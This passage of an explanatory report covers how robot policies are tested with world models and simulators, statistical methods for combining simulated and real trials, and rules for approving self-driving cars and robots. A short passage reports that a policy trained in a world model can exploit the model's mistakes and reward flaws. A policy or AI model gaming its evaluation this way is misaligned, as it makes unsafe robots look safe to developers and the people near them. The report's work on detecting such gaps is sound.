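But the video model sometimes generated things that should not have been there. In one run, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another. The researchers say that contact with small objects is still hard to simulate, and that consistent predictions over a minute or more are still a goal.

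### How well newer world models predict failure

Several groups have since reported close agreement between their own world models and other tests. *ProWorld* (2026), *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) and *Physical Canvas* (2026), whose model covers touch as well as vision, compare predicted success rates with real ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) uses a conventional simulator as its reference. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven existing world models, and the table gives its best result against a simulator.

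| Study | Reference | Evidence | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ProWorld* | Real trials | 12 combinations of policy and task | 0.95 |
| *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* | Real trials | Six policies, 90 sessions each | 0.983 |
| *Physical Canvas* | Real trials | Three policies on four tasks | 0.885, averaged over tasks |
| *DreamTrue* | Simulator | 240 action sequences from four policies | 0.937, for ranks |
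| Zhang and colleagues | Simulator | Five policies on 20 tasks | 0.597, averaged over tasks |

The highest figures come from easier tests. *ProWorld* pools several tasks, so a model could score well by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it could not distinguish between two policies on the same task. Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation within each task. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, the world model received each policy's sequence of actions and only had to predict the outcome. When a policy has to react to predicted images, as in Google DeepMind's tests, an early error can change all the actions and images that follow.

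A high correlation can also hide errors that matter for safety. The line that best fits *ProWorld*'s results is y = 0.82x + 10.53, where x is the real success rate and y the predicted one, both in per cent. A policy that succeeds 10% of the time would have a predicted rate of about 19%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time would have a predicted rate of about 84%. The model therefore makes the worst policies look better than they are. *DreamTrue* reports that its baseline model tended to show failed grasps as successes, which is one cause of such errors. Additional training reduced the average error in success rates from 12.92 to 7.08 percentage points. Google DeepMind's model, by contrast, predicted success rates that were too low, so no single correction would suit every world model.

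Zhang and colleagues also compared the predicted failures with those in the reference simulator. They distinguished between planning failures, such as choosing the wrong object, and failures to carry out a correct plan. The world models' estimates of how often each kind occurred were wrong by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points on average. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed in 66% of the reference runs while grasping the small block and in 16% while placing a block. One world model predicted rates of 6% and 46%, so an engineer who relied on it would have tried to improve placing when grasping caused more of the failures.

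For a safety case, the world models' most serious weakness is that they predict poorly at the boundary between success and failure. Zhang and colleagues tested seven models on 60 pairs of similar conditions between which a policy's success rate changed sharply. The models underestimated the change in 400 of 420 comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0% in the reference simulator. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. The reference simulator is imperfect, so these figures don't show how far the predictions were from reality. But its repeated runs agreed almost perfectly, so chance does not explain the errors.

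### What a validated simulator can still miss

Every simulated success rate depends on the scenarios the tester chose. In simulated tests by Xu and colleagues, the best policy for grasping a particular part of an object succeeded 80% of the time in normal conditions, 55% from a very different camera angle and 15% in severe lighting. Lighting could also change how policies compared. Two policies that switched a device on or off were almost equal in normal light, succeeding 85% and 79% of the time, but in severe lighting one still succeeded 83% of the time and the other only 11%.

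Engineers can only choose test scenarios that they have thought of. The German litter robot could not lift bottle caps that had sunk into the grass, and a simulated lawn would have exposed this only if an engineer had thought to press the caps into it. A world model trained on video may produce some events that its developers did not foresee, but it may also leave out events that are rare in its training data.

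Developers can also tune a policy to the simulator, sometimes without meaning to. A policy trained in a world model is rewarded for whatever works there, including tricks that rely on the model's mistakes. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* therefore recommends checking whether a policy can exploit false contacts or flaws in the reward. Engineers can cause the same problem more slowly by trying dozens of versions and keeping the one with the best simulated score. Real trials of the final version would reveal this, and a second simulator not used in development might too.

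A validation applies only to conditions like those of the paired trials. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the world model Ctrl-World correctly predicted whether success would rise or fall in 75.8% of cases when an object's size changed, but in only 35.9% when its orientation changed. A developer who had validated it only on changes in size would not have discovered how poorly it predicted the effects of orientation. A new gripper changes the contacts that the simulator has to predict, and a new site changes the floor and the light. A new policy may matter just as much, even on the same robot. If every earlier policy approached pallets slowly, the paired trials provide no evidence about how well the simulator predicts a fast approach.

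### Events too dangerous to stage

Developers have little choice but to simulate some dangerous events. Importance sampling for the pallet robot required about 5,000 approaches in which someone steps out at close range, and nobody could responsibly ask volunteers to do that. At the speed of Kim's simulations, all 10,000 runs would take under five hours. Chur and colleagues also point out that simulated tests are easy to repeat, so a developer can run the same dangerous approaches again after every software update.

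Google DeepMind used its video model to look for dangers of this kind. The researchers generated scenes with matching requests, then used an AI model to filter out any that lacked a hazard or an ambiguity. They also left out plainly dangerous requests, such as pouring bleach over an electronic device, because a separate check could refuse those without running the policy. In one scene, a person's hand was near a red block, and the instruction was "Quick, grab the red block!" In the video, the gripper moved towards the block and touched the hand. In another scene, the robot closed a laptop that had scissors lying on it.

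The researchers recreated these scenes with real props, and the robot behaved in the same unsafe way. This is strong evidence that the dangers were real, but it does not show how many of the model's other warnings would have been false or how many dangers the model missed.

For the pallet robot, the developer could repeat the worst simulated approaches in the test aisle with a dummy on a trolley. If the robot hits the dummy, the developer has found a real fault. If it stops in time, the developer has found an error in the simulator and can look for its cause.

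## Combining simulated and real results in one estimate

A simulator that overstates a robot's success rate by ten percentage points can still help to estimate the real rate, as long as real trials measure that error. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for correcting such errors. For example, astronomers can have a computer vision model classify a huge set of galaxy images and have people label a small sample of them, then use the model's average error on the sample to correct its result for the whole set. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to robots. In this version, called SureSim, the simulator replaces the vision model and real trials replace the human labels.

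### How the correction works

The tester draws many test conditions at random, such as which object the robot must pick up and where it lies, and runs the policy in all of them in simulation. The tester then repeats a random few on the real robot, which gives a set of paired trials. In the simplest version, called two-stage, the estimated real success rate is:

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

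Each result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The first term is the average result of N simulations with no matching real trial. It is precise because N can be large, but it includes the simulator's errors. The second term, the rectifier, is the average of the real result Y_i minus the simulated result f_i over the n paired trials. If the simulator overstates the success rate by ten percentage points on average, the first term will be about ten points too high and the second will be about minus ten points. Adding the two terms cancels the simulator's error on average, however inaccurate the simulator is.

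A bad simulator makes the estimate less precise, though. The standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the true rate by chance, is:

SE = √(s_f²/N + s_d²/n)

Here s_f² is the variance of the simulated results and s_d² is the variance of the real-minus-simulated differences. Running more simulations shrinks only the first part. The second part depends on how often the simulated and real results differ on individual trials.

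### An example with 50 paired trials

Suppose a policy succeeds in 35 of 50 real trials, in 40 of the 50 matching simulations, and in 77% of 950 further simulations. The rectifier is 70% − 80% = −10%, so the estimate is 77% − 10% = 67%.

The precision depends on how many trials the simulator and the robot disagree in, which can't be determined from these totals. If they disagree in nine of the 50 trials, with seven successes only in simulation and two only in reality, the differences have a variance of 9/50 − 0.1² = 0.17. If they disagree in 15, with ten successes only in simulation and five only in reality, the totals are the same but the variance is 0.29.

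| Evidence | Standard error | Equivalent number of real trials |
|---|---|---|
| 50 real trials alone | 0.065 | 50 |
| With simulation, 9 disagreements | 0.060 | 59 |
| With simulation, 15 disagreements | 0.077 | 35 |

With nine disagreements, the simulations improve the estimate about as much as nine extra real trials would, and a normal approximation gives a 95% interval from 55% to 79%. With 15 disagreements, the tester would have got a better estimate by ignoring the simulator. Running a million more simulations would hardly help in either case. With nine disagreements, it would raise the equivalent number of real trials from 59 to at most 62.

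This method needs the simulator to predict which individual trials a given policy will fail. The rank correlations that developers publish compare average success rates across policies, so a simulator can rank policies almost perfectly and still be of little use for this method.

### What SureSim saved

Badithela and colleagues tested two policies on a Franka Panda arm. One was a diffusion policy, which produces movements by gradually removing noise. They trained it only to put a tomato on a plate, then tested it with other objects. The other was the vision-language-action model π0, which they trained further to put seven kinds of object in a box. They used about 120 real objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. The additional simulations used objects from an existing library.

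The scores included partial credit, such as for a grasp without a correct release. For the diffusion policy, each paired test averaged five real runs with one object, so 60 tests required 300 runs. For π0, each test used one object in one starting position. The results are averages over 100 random selections from the real data.

| | Diffusion policy | π0, four positions | π0, three easier positions |
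|---|---|---|---|
| Paired tests | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Further simulations | 700 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Average real score | 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Correlation between paired results | 0.70 | 0.59 | −0.05 |
| Variance of real scores | 0.104 | 0.138 | 0.014 |
| Variance of differences | 0.054 | 0.090 | 0.029 |
| Saving in hardware tests | Over 25% | Over 20% | None |

The researchers calculated that, without simulation, they would have needed roughly 75 to 80 real tests to get an interval as narrow as the one from 60 paired tests. This reduction is useful, but it doesn't account for the work of building the simulator, modelling the objects and aligning the cameras.

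The normal approximation would have given a larger figure, about 100 real tests for the diffusion policy. Badithela and colleagues used a more cautious interval that is valid for any number of trials, provided the scores have known limits. For each possible value of the true average, the software starts with a small imaginary stake and bets against that value as the results come in. If the value is correct, the stake is unlikely ever to grow large, so the software rules out any value for which it does. The remaining values form the interval.

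The poor result in the last column matters most for safety. π0 almost always succeeded from the three easier positions, and the simulator did not predict its few real failures. The differences varied twice as much as the real scores did, and simulation made the estimate worse. A robot nearly ready for deployment should also fail rarely, so its developer may well face the same problem.

Badithela and colleagues offer a hedged variant for testers who don't know in advance whether their simulator is good enough. For 90% confidence, the tester calculates a 92.5% interval from the simulated and real results combined, and a 97.5% interval from the real trials alone. There is at least a 90% chance that both intervals contain the true average, so the tester can keep the range where they overlap. This limits the harm a bad simulator can do, but makes the interval slightly wider when the simulator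 is good. The variant did not improve on real trials alone in the case with almost no correlation.

### Giving the simulator less weight

The tester can also keep a poor simulator from doing harm by reducing its influence. The method of control variates adds a weight β:

μ̂ = (1/n) Σ Y_i + β [(1/N) Σ f_j − (1/n) Σ f_i]

A weight of 1 gives the two-stage estimate, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. With the best weight, the variance of the estimate is:

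(Var(Y)/n) × (1 − ρ² N/(N + n))

Here ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results of the paired trials. In the example with nine disagreements, ρ is 0.55 and the best weight is about 0.59. The estimate becomes 68%, and the 50 pairs are as informative as about 70 real trials instead of 59. With 15 disagreements, the weight falls to 0.24 and the pairs are as informative as about 52 real trials, so the simulator adds almost no information but doesn't make the estimate less precise.

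In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used control variates to evaluate a self-driving policy at NVIDIA. Their simulator rebuilt scenes from recorded drives, so each real drive had a close simulated match. For driving at intersections, they combined 138 of these pairs with 781 further simulations to estimate the average distance to the nearest vehicle. This reduced the variance of the estimate by 82.9%, so real driving alone would have needed 807 samples for an equally narrow interval. Across two measures and two types of road, the reduction ranged from 69.5% to 82.9%.

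These gains are far larger than SureSim's because the real and simulated results had a correlation above 0.9. But the distance to the nearest vehicle probably depends heavily on the amount of traffic, which the simulator copies from the recording. The correlation may therefore be a poor guide to how well the simulator would predict a dangerous decision by the policy.

In the same study, a four-legged robot followed commands to move at given speeds. The correlation was only 0.07, and 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then used 40 of their 200 pairs to train a small model that predicted the real error from the simulated error and the command, which brought the total reduction to about 6%. They write that achieving this without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure seems too high because it leaves out the pairs used to train the model.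 By the usual formula, about 13 more real tests would have reduced the variance as much.

The weight is also a problem, because the tester normally has to estimate it from the same few pairs. Badithela and colleagues checked the intervals from *Sim2Val* on artificial data with a known average. The intervals missed that average more often than they should have when the correlation was very high and there were many simulations. In a safety case, this is much worse than an interval that is slightly too wide, because nothing warns the reader of the error. The intervals also widen quickly, becoming ten times as wide when the required confidence rises from 90% to 99.9%, compared with twice as wide under a normal approximation. Badithela and colleagues were testing a rival method, but anyone can repeat the check.

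### A shared protocol for laboratories

Xu and colleagues built prediction-powered inference into MetaFine, their framework for testing fine manipulation. After a laboratory copies its workspace into simulation, MetaFine draws the test conditions and randomly selects which ones the laboratory must repeat on its robot.

Xu and colleagues tested the protocol on two policies that had to pick up a block shaped like the letter E. For each policy, they ran 1,000 simulations and three sets of 20 paired trials. They also ran 300 separate real trials as a reference.

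| Policy | 20 real trials alone, three sets | Combined estimate, three sets | 300 real trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 75%, 55%, 75% | 70%, 66%, 71% | 65.0% |
| π0 | 65%, 65%, 55% | 57%, 57%, 62% | 60.3% |

All six combined estimates are closer to the reference than the estimates from the matching real trials alone. The standard deviation across the sets fell from 11.5 to 2.6 percentage points for π0.5 and from 5.8 to 2.9 for π0.

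However, the trial-by-trial results suggest that luck played a large part. The simulator and the robot disagreed in 19 of 60 pairs for π0.5 and in 15 of 60 for π0. At that rate, the standard error of a combined estimate from 20 pairs should be about 12.5 points for π0.5, compared with 10.4 for the real trials alone, and about 11.3 compared with 10.9 for π0. The combined estimates should therefore have varied slightly more than the real ones, and three sets per policy are too few to show that they would normally vary less.

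### What the guarantee assumes

A 95% interval from any of these methods is an interval for the average over the conditions the tester sampled. It applies to the robot's work only if those conditions are drawn at random from the true operating domain. Suppose the pallet robot succeeds in 90% of tasks in good light and 60% in dim light, and 30% of its work is in dim light, so its true success rate is 81%. If the tester samples only well-lit aisles, the interval will narrow around 90% as the number of trials grows.

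Random sampling is difficult even in a laboratory. Badithela and colleagues wanted thousands of real objects with matching 3D models, but no such collection exists, so they had to assume that their toy kitchen items and the library's objects came from the same population. In simulation, π0 scored an average of 0.82 with the paired objects and 0.77 with the others. The method subtracts this difference from the real score. That is correct if the gap is due to chance, but not if the library contains harder objects. For driving, Luo and colleagues warn that companies tend to collect data on interesting or safety-critical scenes, which makes the sample unrepresentative.

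Some researchers choose their real trials to learn more from each one. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) does this within a budget of 100 trials, varying the camera viewpoint, table height and object position. Trials chosen this way are not a random sample, so a plain average of the differences between simulated and real results is no longer a valid correction.

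The method also assumes that each real trial is paired with a faithful simulation of it. Random mismatches, such as an object a centimetre out of place, only make the estimate less precise. To reduce them, Badithela and colleagues gave the policy the same random seed in both settings and averaged 20 simulated runs from slightly different positions around each real one. A much worse error is to treat the paired simulations differently from the rest. In the example with 50 pairs, an engineer might adjust the 50 paired scenes until they reproduced the real results, and leave the other 950 unchanged. The rectifier would then be zero, and the estimate would be 77% instead of 67%, with a very small standard error. The tester should therefore finish adjusting the simulator before running the paired trials, or collect new pairs after changing it.

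Finally, the policy must stay the same. After an update, the old differences describe a policy no longer in use, so the developer needs new pairs. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to make some use of the old results. A model trained on data from earlier versions, simulators or other places predicts how well the current policy will do in a given scene. Real trials of the current policy then correct the model's average error, so misleading old data can make the estimate less precise but not biased.

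The method reduced the variance of the estimate by 38.4% in a test with 1,000 results from each of five earlier driving policies and 200 from the current one. But the "real" results in that test came from a detailed simulator. Using American results to help evaluate a policy in Germany reduced the variance by 15% to 20%. The method also helped with a real robot arm stacking blocks, where 5,000 simulated runs of a different policy supplemented 100 real ones.

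### Why a good average can hide rare harm

Suppose robot A always passes people 1 m away. Robot B passes them 1.2 m away in 99% of encounters and hits them in the other 1%. B's average distance is about 1.19 m, so it looks safer than A on a measure like the one in *Sim2Val*. A success rate also fails to show how serious failures are, because it counts a dropped apple and a crushed hand as one failure each.

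The developer could instead estimate the rate of harm by scoring each trial 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. But simulation then makes the estimate look more precise than it is. Suppose 50 paired trials produce no collisions, either in simulation or in the real world, and 950 further simulations produce one. The estimated collision rate is about 0.1%. Because the pairs never disagreed, the normal approximation gives an upper limit of about 0.3%.

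That limit is far too low. The real collision rate can exceed the simulated one only through collisions that the simulator fails to show:

P(real collision) ≤ P(simulated collision) + P(real collision where the simulation shows none)

Only real trials can put an upper limit on the last term. By the 3/n rule, 50 paired trials without a missed collision still leave that limit at almost 6%. To lower it to one in 10,000, the developer would need about 30,000 such trials, however many simulations they had run. SureSim's cautious intervals avoid the false precision only by staying wide.

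### Work on the worst cases

Some measures describe the worst outcomes directly. Conditional value at risk, for example, is the average outcome in a chosen worst share of cases. For the worst 1% of encounters, it is 1 m for robot A and zero for robot B. *Risk-Aware Robotics*, a 2024 survey cited by Sinha and colleagues, covers the use of such measures in planning, control and verification. Sinha and colleagues call for safety metrics that separate failures by severity.

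Measures of tail risk are hard to estimate from combined simulated and real data. In 50 paired trials, the worst 5% of cases amount to two or three trials, which is too few to correct a simulator. *Sim2Val* and *X4Val* both deal only with averages and leave tail risk to future work.

If a robot has 300 independent encounters with people in real trials, the tester can be 95% confident, without any simulation, that at most 1% of encounters under the same conditions will be closer than the closest of the 300. The tester cannot tell from this result how much closer those encounters might be.

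Researchers use importance sampling in rare-event simulation to estimate how often a self-driving policy will fail dangerously. Badithela and colleagues cite a 2018 example by O'Kelly, who also worked on SureSim, and others. Badithela's team cautions that the real distribution of conditions is hard to model in simulation, which can bias the resulting guarantee.

A developer could combine the two methods by using paired trials to correct the simulator in dangerous situations. For the pallet robot, a worker steps out at close range in one approach in 1,000, and in simulation 4% of those cases end in a collision. The developer could draw 100 such cases at random and repeat them in the test aisle with a dummy. If the robot hits the dummy in seven trials, compared with four of the matching simulations, the corrected collision rate is 7% of step-outs. This is about one collision in 14,000 approaches,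 compared with one in 25,000 from simulation alone.

The uncertainty is still large. If the simulator and the robot disagreed in five of the 100 cases, the 95% interval for step-outs would run from roughly 3% to 11%.

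## What regulators and standards require before operation

After a developer estimates how often a robot will hit someone, somebody has to decide whether that rate is acceptable. A government minister will decide for driverless cars in Great Britain, while the manufacturer decides for most machines sold in the European Union or the United States and is accountable for the result afterward. The rules for road vehicles are the most detailed, especially on when to trust a simulator.

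### Great Britain's self-driving test

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State for Transport must authorise a car before it may drive itself on British roads without a human monitoring it. The car first needs type approval, which confirms that its design meets technical standards, and must then satisfy the self-driving test. The test requires that the manufacturer has designed or adapted the car so that a particular feature lets it travel autonomously, and that the car can do so safely and legally using that feature.

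The Act requires a statement of safety principles to define "safely". The principles should aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and to make the roads safer than they would be without those vehicles. *Automated vehicles* (2026), the Department for Transport's consultation on a draft statement, explains that "careful and competent" is a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or distracted. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this standard and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a higher standard, while others doubted that the vehicles could meet this one.

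The draft has ten principles. A self-driving vehicle should:

1. obey traffic laws and the Highway Code
2. stay under control at all times
3. predict, detect and respond to hazards
4. adapt to the road and the weather
5. behave predictably
6. improve road safety for everyone, without a disproportionate increase in risk for any group
7. interact safely with other road users, particularly those most at risk
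8. interact safely with the emergency services
9. drive itself only within the limits of its design
10. take account of the territory where it operates

None of these contains a number. The Department considered a target, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, but expects early British deployments to be too small to show whether a vehicle meets it. Fifty cars that each drive 40,000 miles a year would cover two million miles. If they had serious crashes at the same rate as the human drivers in Waymo's American comparison, 0.21 per million miles, they would have about a two-in-three chance of finishing the year without one. Collision figures also become available only after the minister has had to decide.

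The Department therefore relies on behaviour, reasoning that if vehicles behave like careful and competent drivers, they will collectively be as safe as such drivers. Two British agencies have adapted the framework that driving examiners use. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering whether to compare automated lane-keeping systems with a driver good enough to enter examiner training.

A driving examiner can infer a lot from a short test because people share abilities that nobody needs to check. Someone who drives well in traffic for forty minutes will almost certainly recognise a child in a dinosaur costume, while a learned policy that drives equally well might not. A behavioural test is a good way to reject a bad vehicle, but it provides little evidence about rare failures.

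The Department says that evidence for authorisation can come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, but the draft principles do not set out how much each should count. Under the tenth principle, any comparison with human drivers should represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. This condition is difficult to meet because a developer cannot simply look up such drivers' crash rate. One operator instead compares its vehicles with a model of an ideal driver who never gets tired or distracted, so the result depends on the model as well as on the vehicle.

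Much of the British system does not exist yet. The consultation on the draft statement of safety principles closed on 9 September 2026, and techUK, a trade association that supports the draft, says in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that the Department will now analyse the responses. The government plans to put the final statement before Parliament in 2027, according to Lightwood's *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The Department still has to consult on the authorisation process. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026) gives late 2027 as the expected date for the full framework. Until then, developers can run trials and driverless pilots, but they can't obtain authorisation under the Act.

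### The United Nations rules and the credibility of simulators

On 24 June 2026, a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted the same technical rules for automated driving under two treaties, in separate votes. Twelve parties, including China, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, voted for a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained. Each party now decides how much of that regulation to adopt into its own law.

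UN Regulation No. 185, under a 1958 agreement, has more direct effect. An authority in one participating country approves a type of vehicle and the others recognise the approval, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle security company. The regulation was not yet in force in late 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of it on 30 July, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months. It can therefore take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) gave "roughly one month", which does not fit the treaty procedure.

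The rules require a manufacturer to have an audited safety management system, which covers how the company finds and controls risks from design to everyday use. The manufacturer must also present a safety case of the kind SACE and UL 4600 call for, supported by virtual, track and road tests. After deployment, it must monitor its vehicles and report safety-related events. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, notes that the draft's requirements for driving are qualitative. For example, the system's driving behaviour "shall not cause a collision".

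Japan's representative told the forum that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and reporting than on pass-or-fail tests (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026). This avoids a fixed set of tests that developers could tune their software to pass, but it makes the result depend heavily on the assessor's skill.

Manufacturers must show that their simulators are credible. GlobalAutoRegs reports that an amendment proposed in June and included in the package put to the vote requires them to document the scope of each simulation toolchain (the simulator together with the models and software around it) and identify its limitations. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type approval of fully automated vehicles, already had a similar requirement. It covers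 five properties of a toolchain. The pallet robot can illustrate these properties, although it is not a road vehicle.

| Property | Question for the pallet robot's simulator |
|---|---|
| Capability | Can it represent a worker stepping out from behind a stack? |
| Accuracy | How closely do its stopping distances match those in paired trials? |
| Correctness | Are the code and the input data free of errors? |
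| Usability | Do the people who run it have the necessary training? |
| Fitness for purpose | Does it cover the loads, floors and postures found in aisle 12? |

The last question prevents a developer from validating a simulator for ranking policies and then using it to estimate collision rates. But the draft sets no numerical performance thresholds, so an assessor has to judge how much simulator error is acceptable for a given claim.

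An assessor can also ask for demonstrations or further tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standards body SAE proposed in April that these confirmatory tests check whether the manufacturer's own results are accurate. Like the sample in Aurora's audit, a few random checks could easily miss an isolated error. The assessor would do better to concentrate on conditions near the manufacturer's documented limits, where the simulator is most likely to be wrong.

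Regulators are also discussing whether virtual tests could replace physical ones in other vehicle rules. GlobalAutoRegs reports that a workshop left open how to define levels of credibility, what safety margins to add for uncertainty and what qualifications assessors need. Guidance on interpreting the new rules was still in draft in the spring, with a revised version due at a meeting in September (GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026)). Without common guidance, one authority might accept a simulator that another would reject. Under mutual recognition, a manufacturer could then apply to the more lenient authority and use its approval elsewhere.

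These rules cover road vehicles that carry passengers or goods, so they do not apply to a humanoid robot in a kitchen. Expert groups have suggested that delivery robots and urban shuttles may need separate vehicle categories (GlobalAutoRegs).

### Self-certification in the United States

American vehicle manufacturers certify their own vehicles to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover matters such as brakes, lights and crash protection. According to Sidley, the US had no federal regulation of automated driving comparable to the EU's as of March 2026. A conventional car with self-driving software can therefore meet every federal standard without the federal government having assessed how well the software drives.

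States can add their own requirements. California requires a permit from its motor vehicle department before a company deploys driverless cars. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced in Congress in February 2026, is intended to replace the state-by-state rules with a clearer federal framework.

The American vote for the UN regulation did not change domestic law. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, explains in *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) that each party is expected to start a national process for adopting some or all of the text, and to give a written reason if it decides it cannot. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not adopt the regulation.

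US federal law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which is an obstacle to requiring that automated cars be free from unreasonable risk. A manufacturer can certify that a car stops within a stated distance under stated conditions, because anyone can repeat the test and get much the same answer, but no comparable test shows that a car is free from unreasonable risk. A short list of objective tests for automated driving would be easier to enforce, but it would cover only a tiny part of what the car will meet on the road. The UN rules use a less precise standard to cover more of those situations.

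### European machinery law

The EU's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027 and covers industrial robots and many other machines. For most of them, the manufacturer carries out the assessment itself, and no authority has to approve the machine before it goes on sale. The manufacturer identifies and reduces the risks, compiles technical documentation, signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark.

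Some machines and safety components need an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated for the purpose. These include safety components that ensure safety functions and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches", and machines with such systems built in. For those machines, the notified body has to assess only the built-in systems.

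A learned component triggers this requirement only if it performs a safety function, meaning one that acts as a protective measure against a risk. Suppose a robot has a vision-language-action model that decides what to pick up, and a conventional circuit that stops the arm when someone comes near. The manufacturer can do its own assessment of that robot, unless another entry on the list applies. If the manufacturer adds a learned gate that recognises bleach and stops the robot from pouring it, the gate probably performs a safety function and may need outside assessment.

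This gives manufacturers an awkward incentive to leave out the gate and so avoid the notified body, although they would still have to deal with the risk of toxic gas in some other way. They might also argue that a network whose weights stay fixed after sale isn't "self-evolving". A learned balance controller is another difficult case because it keeps a humanoid from falling on people but also controls ordinary walking.

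The Regulation also prohibits autonomous machines whose control systems have self-evolving behaviour from acting beyond their defined task and movement space. An engineer can enforce the movement space with a safety-rated limit, but the task is harder to enforce when the manufacturer sells the robot as able to do whatever the owner asks. A task defined as "household assistance" would exclude hardly anything, while a list of twenty approved tasks would give the assessor something to test. The technical documentation must include test results, but unlike the vehicle rules, the Regulation has no detailed scheme for judging whether a simulator is credible.

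The Machinery Regulation also overlaps with the AI Act. The original AI Act treated an AI safety component as high-risk if the relevant product law required third-party assessment, so a learned gate could have had to satisfy both laws from August 2027. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, postponed the high-risk duties for AI in regulated products to August 2028, so manufacturers will not face them for at least the first eighteen months that the Machinery Regulation applies.

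### What a certified arm leaves open

Technical standards add detail to the law's general requirements. They are usually voluntary, but in the EU, a machine that follows a standard formally recognised by the Commission is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Its first part covers the robot as the manufacturer supplies it. The second covers the finished application, including the gripper, the objects it handles and the surrounding space. The integrator, the firm that installs the robot, normally assesses a particular job against the second part. A certificate for the arm alone, such as the one for Mantis Robotics' fenceless arm, is evidence about its safety-rated stops and limits, but it cannot cover a job that had not been specified when the arm was certified.

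A robot running a general-purpose policy can be given new tasks after the integrator has left. Suppose the integrator limited the arm's contact force to 50 newtons, assuming it would touch people with a padded gripper over an area of 5 cm², at a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. If a worker then asks the robot to pass a knife and the blade touches someone over an area of 0.05 cm², the same force produces 1,000 newtons per square centimetre. The robot would cut that person badly without exceeding its certified force limit.

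The integrator could restrict the robot to objects in the original assessment and use a runtime gate to block the rest. That gate has to recognise a knife, so the application's safety depends on a learned component that the arm's certificate does not cover. A gripper that can't hold a knife is more dependable, but it gives up some of the flexibility the customer paid for.

ISO 13482 is more relevant to household robots. Its 2014 edition, written well before vision-language-action models, covers personal care robots, including mobile servants and machines that carry people or physically assist them. ISO's revision extends it to service robots more generally. ISO 25785-1, which covers industrial mobile robots that must balance actively, is still in preparation, with publication planned for 2028. Even when it is finished, a manufacturer of household humanoids will have to justify applying it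 to a home with stairs, pets and toddlers.

In 2026, China published a standards system for humanoid robots and embodied AI, which is a plan for a family of standards covering components, complete machines, applications, and safety and ethics. It should help manufacturers and test laboratories use the same terms and methods. A topic listed in the plan may not yet have a finished test, and a standard does not govern permission to operate unless a law makes compliance compulsory.

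### Could a household humanoid go on sale?

In all four of these places, a company could probably decide on its own judgement to sell a 60 kg humanoid, controlled by a learned policy, that cooks, cleans and follows spoken instructions. At most, part of the machine would need outside assessment.

| Place | Who judges first | Outside assessment before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Great Britain | The manufacturer, under machinery and product safety law | Normally none. The Automated Vehicles Act covers road vehicles |
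| European Union, from 20 January 2027 | The manufacturer | A notified body, for self-evolving learned systems that perform safety functions |
| United States | The manufacturer | No general federal approval. The consumer safety regulator can act against a dangerous product afterwards |
| China | The manufacturer, under general product rules | None under the 2026 standards system itself |

The European entry is the least certain. The Machinery Regulation excludes some domestic appliances that electrical or radio equipment law already covers, so the company would first have to determine which law applies to a humanoid. In each place the company would still be responsible for selling a safe product, and a court might later disagree with its judgement.

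A driverless car in Britain needs a minister's authorisation, but a robot carrying boiling water past a child does not. This is partly because a 1,500 kg car at 13 m/s has about 4,000 times the kinetic energy of a 60 kg robot walking at 1 m/s. Cars also endanger strangers on public roads, whereas the buyer of a robot has chosen to live with it. But a slow robot can still start a fire by leaving a blanket on a heater, and the buyer's children and visitors did not choose the robot.

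### Approval first or responsibility afterwards

The strongest reason for prior approval is that copies of a robot share their faults. Suppose a software fault injures someone once in 100,000 hours of use, and 10,000 households each run the robot for four hours a day. The fault would injure someone every two and a half days on average, and several injuries could occur before anyone connected them. A company racing to reach the market also has an interest in judging its own evidence generously. An outside assessor can question gaps in that evidence, such as simulations in which every person is standing up.

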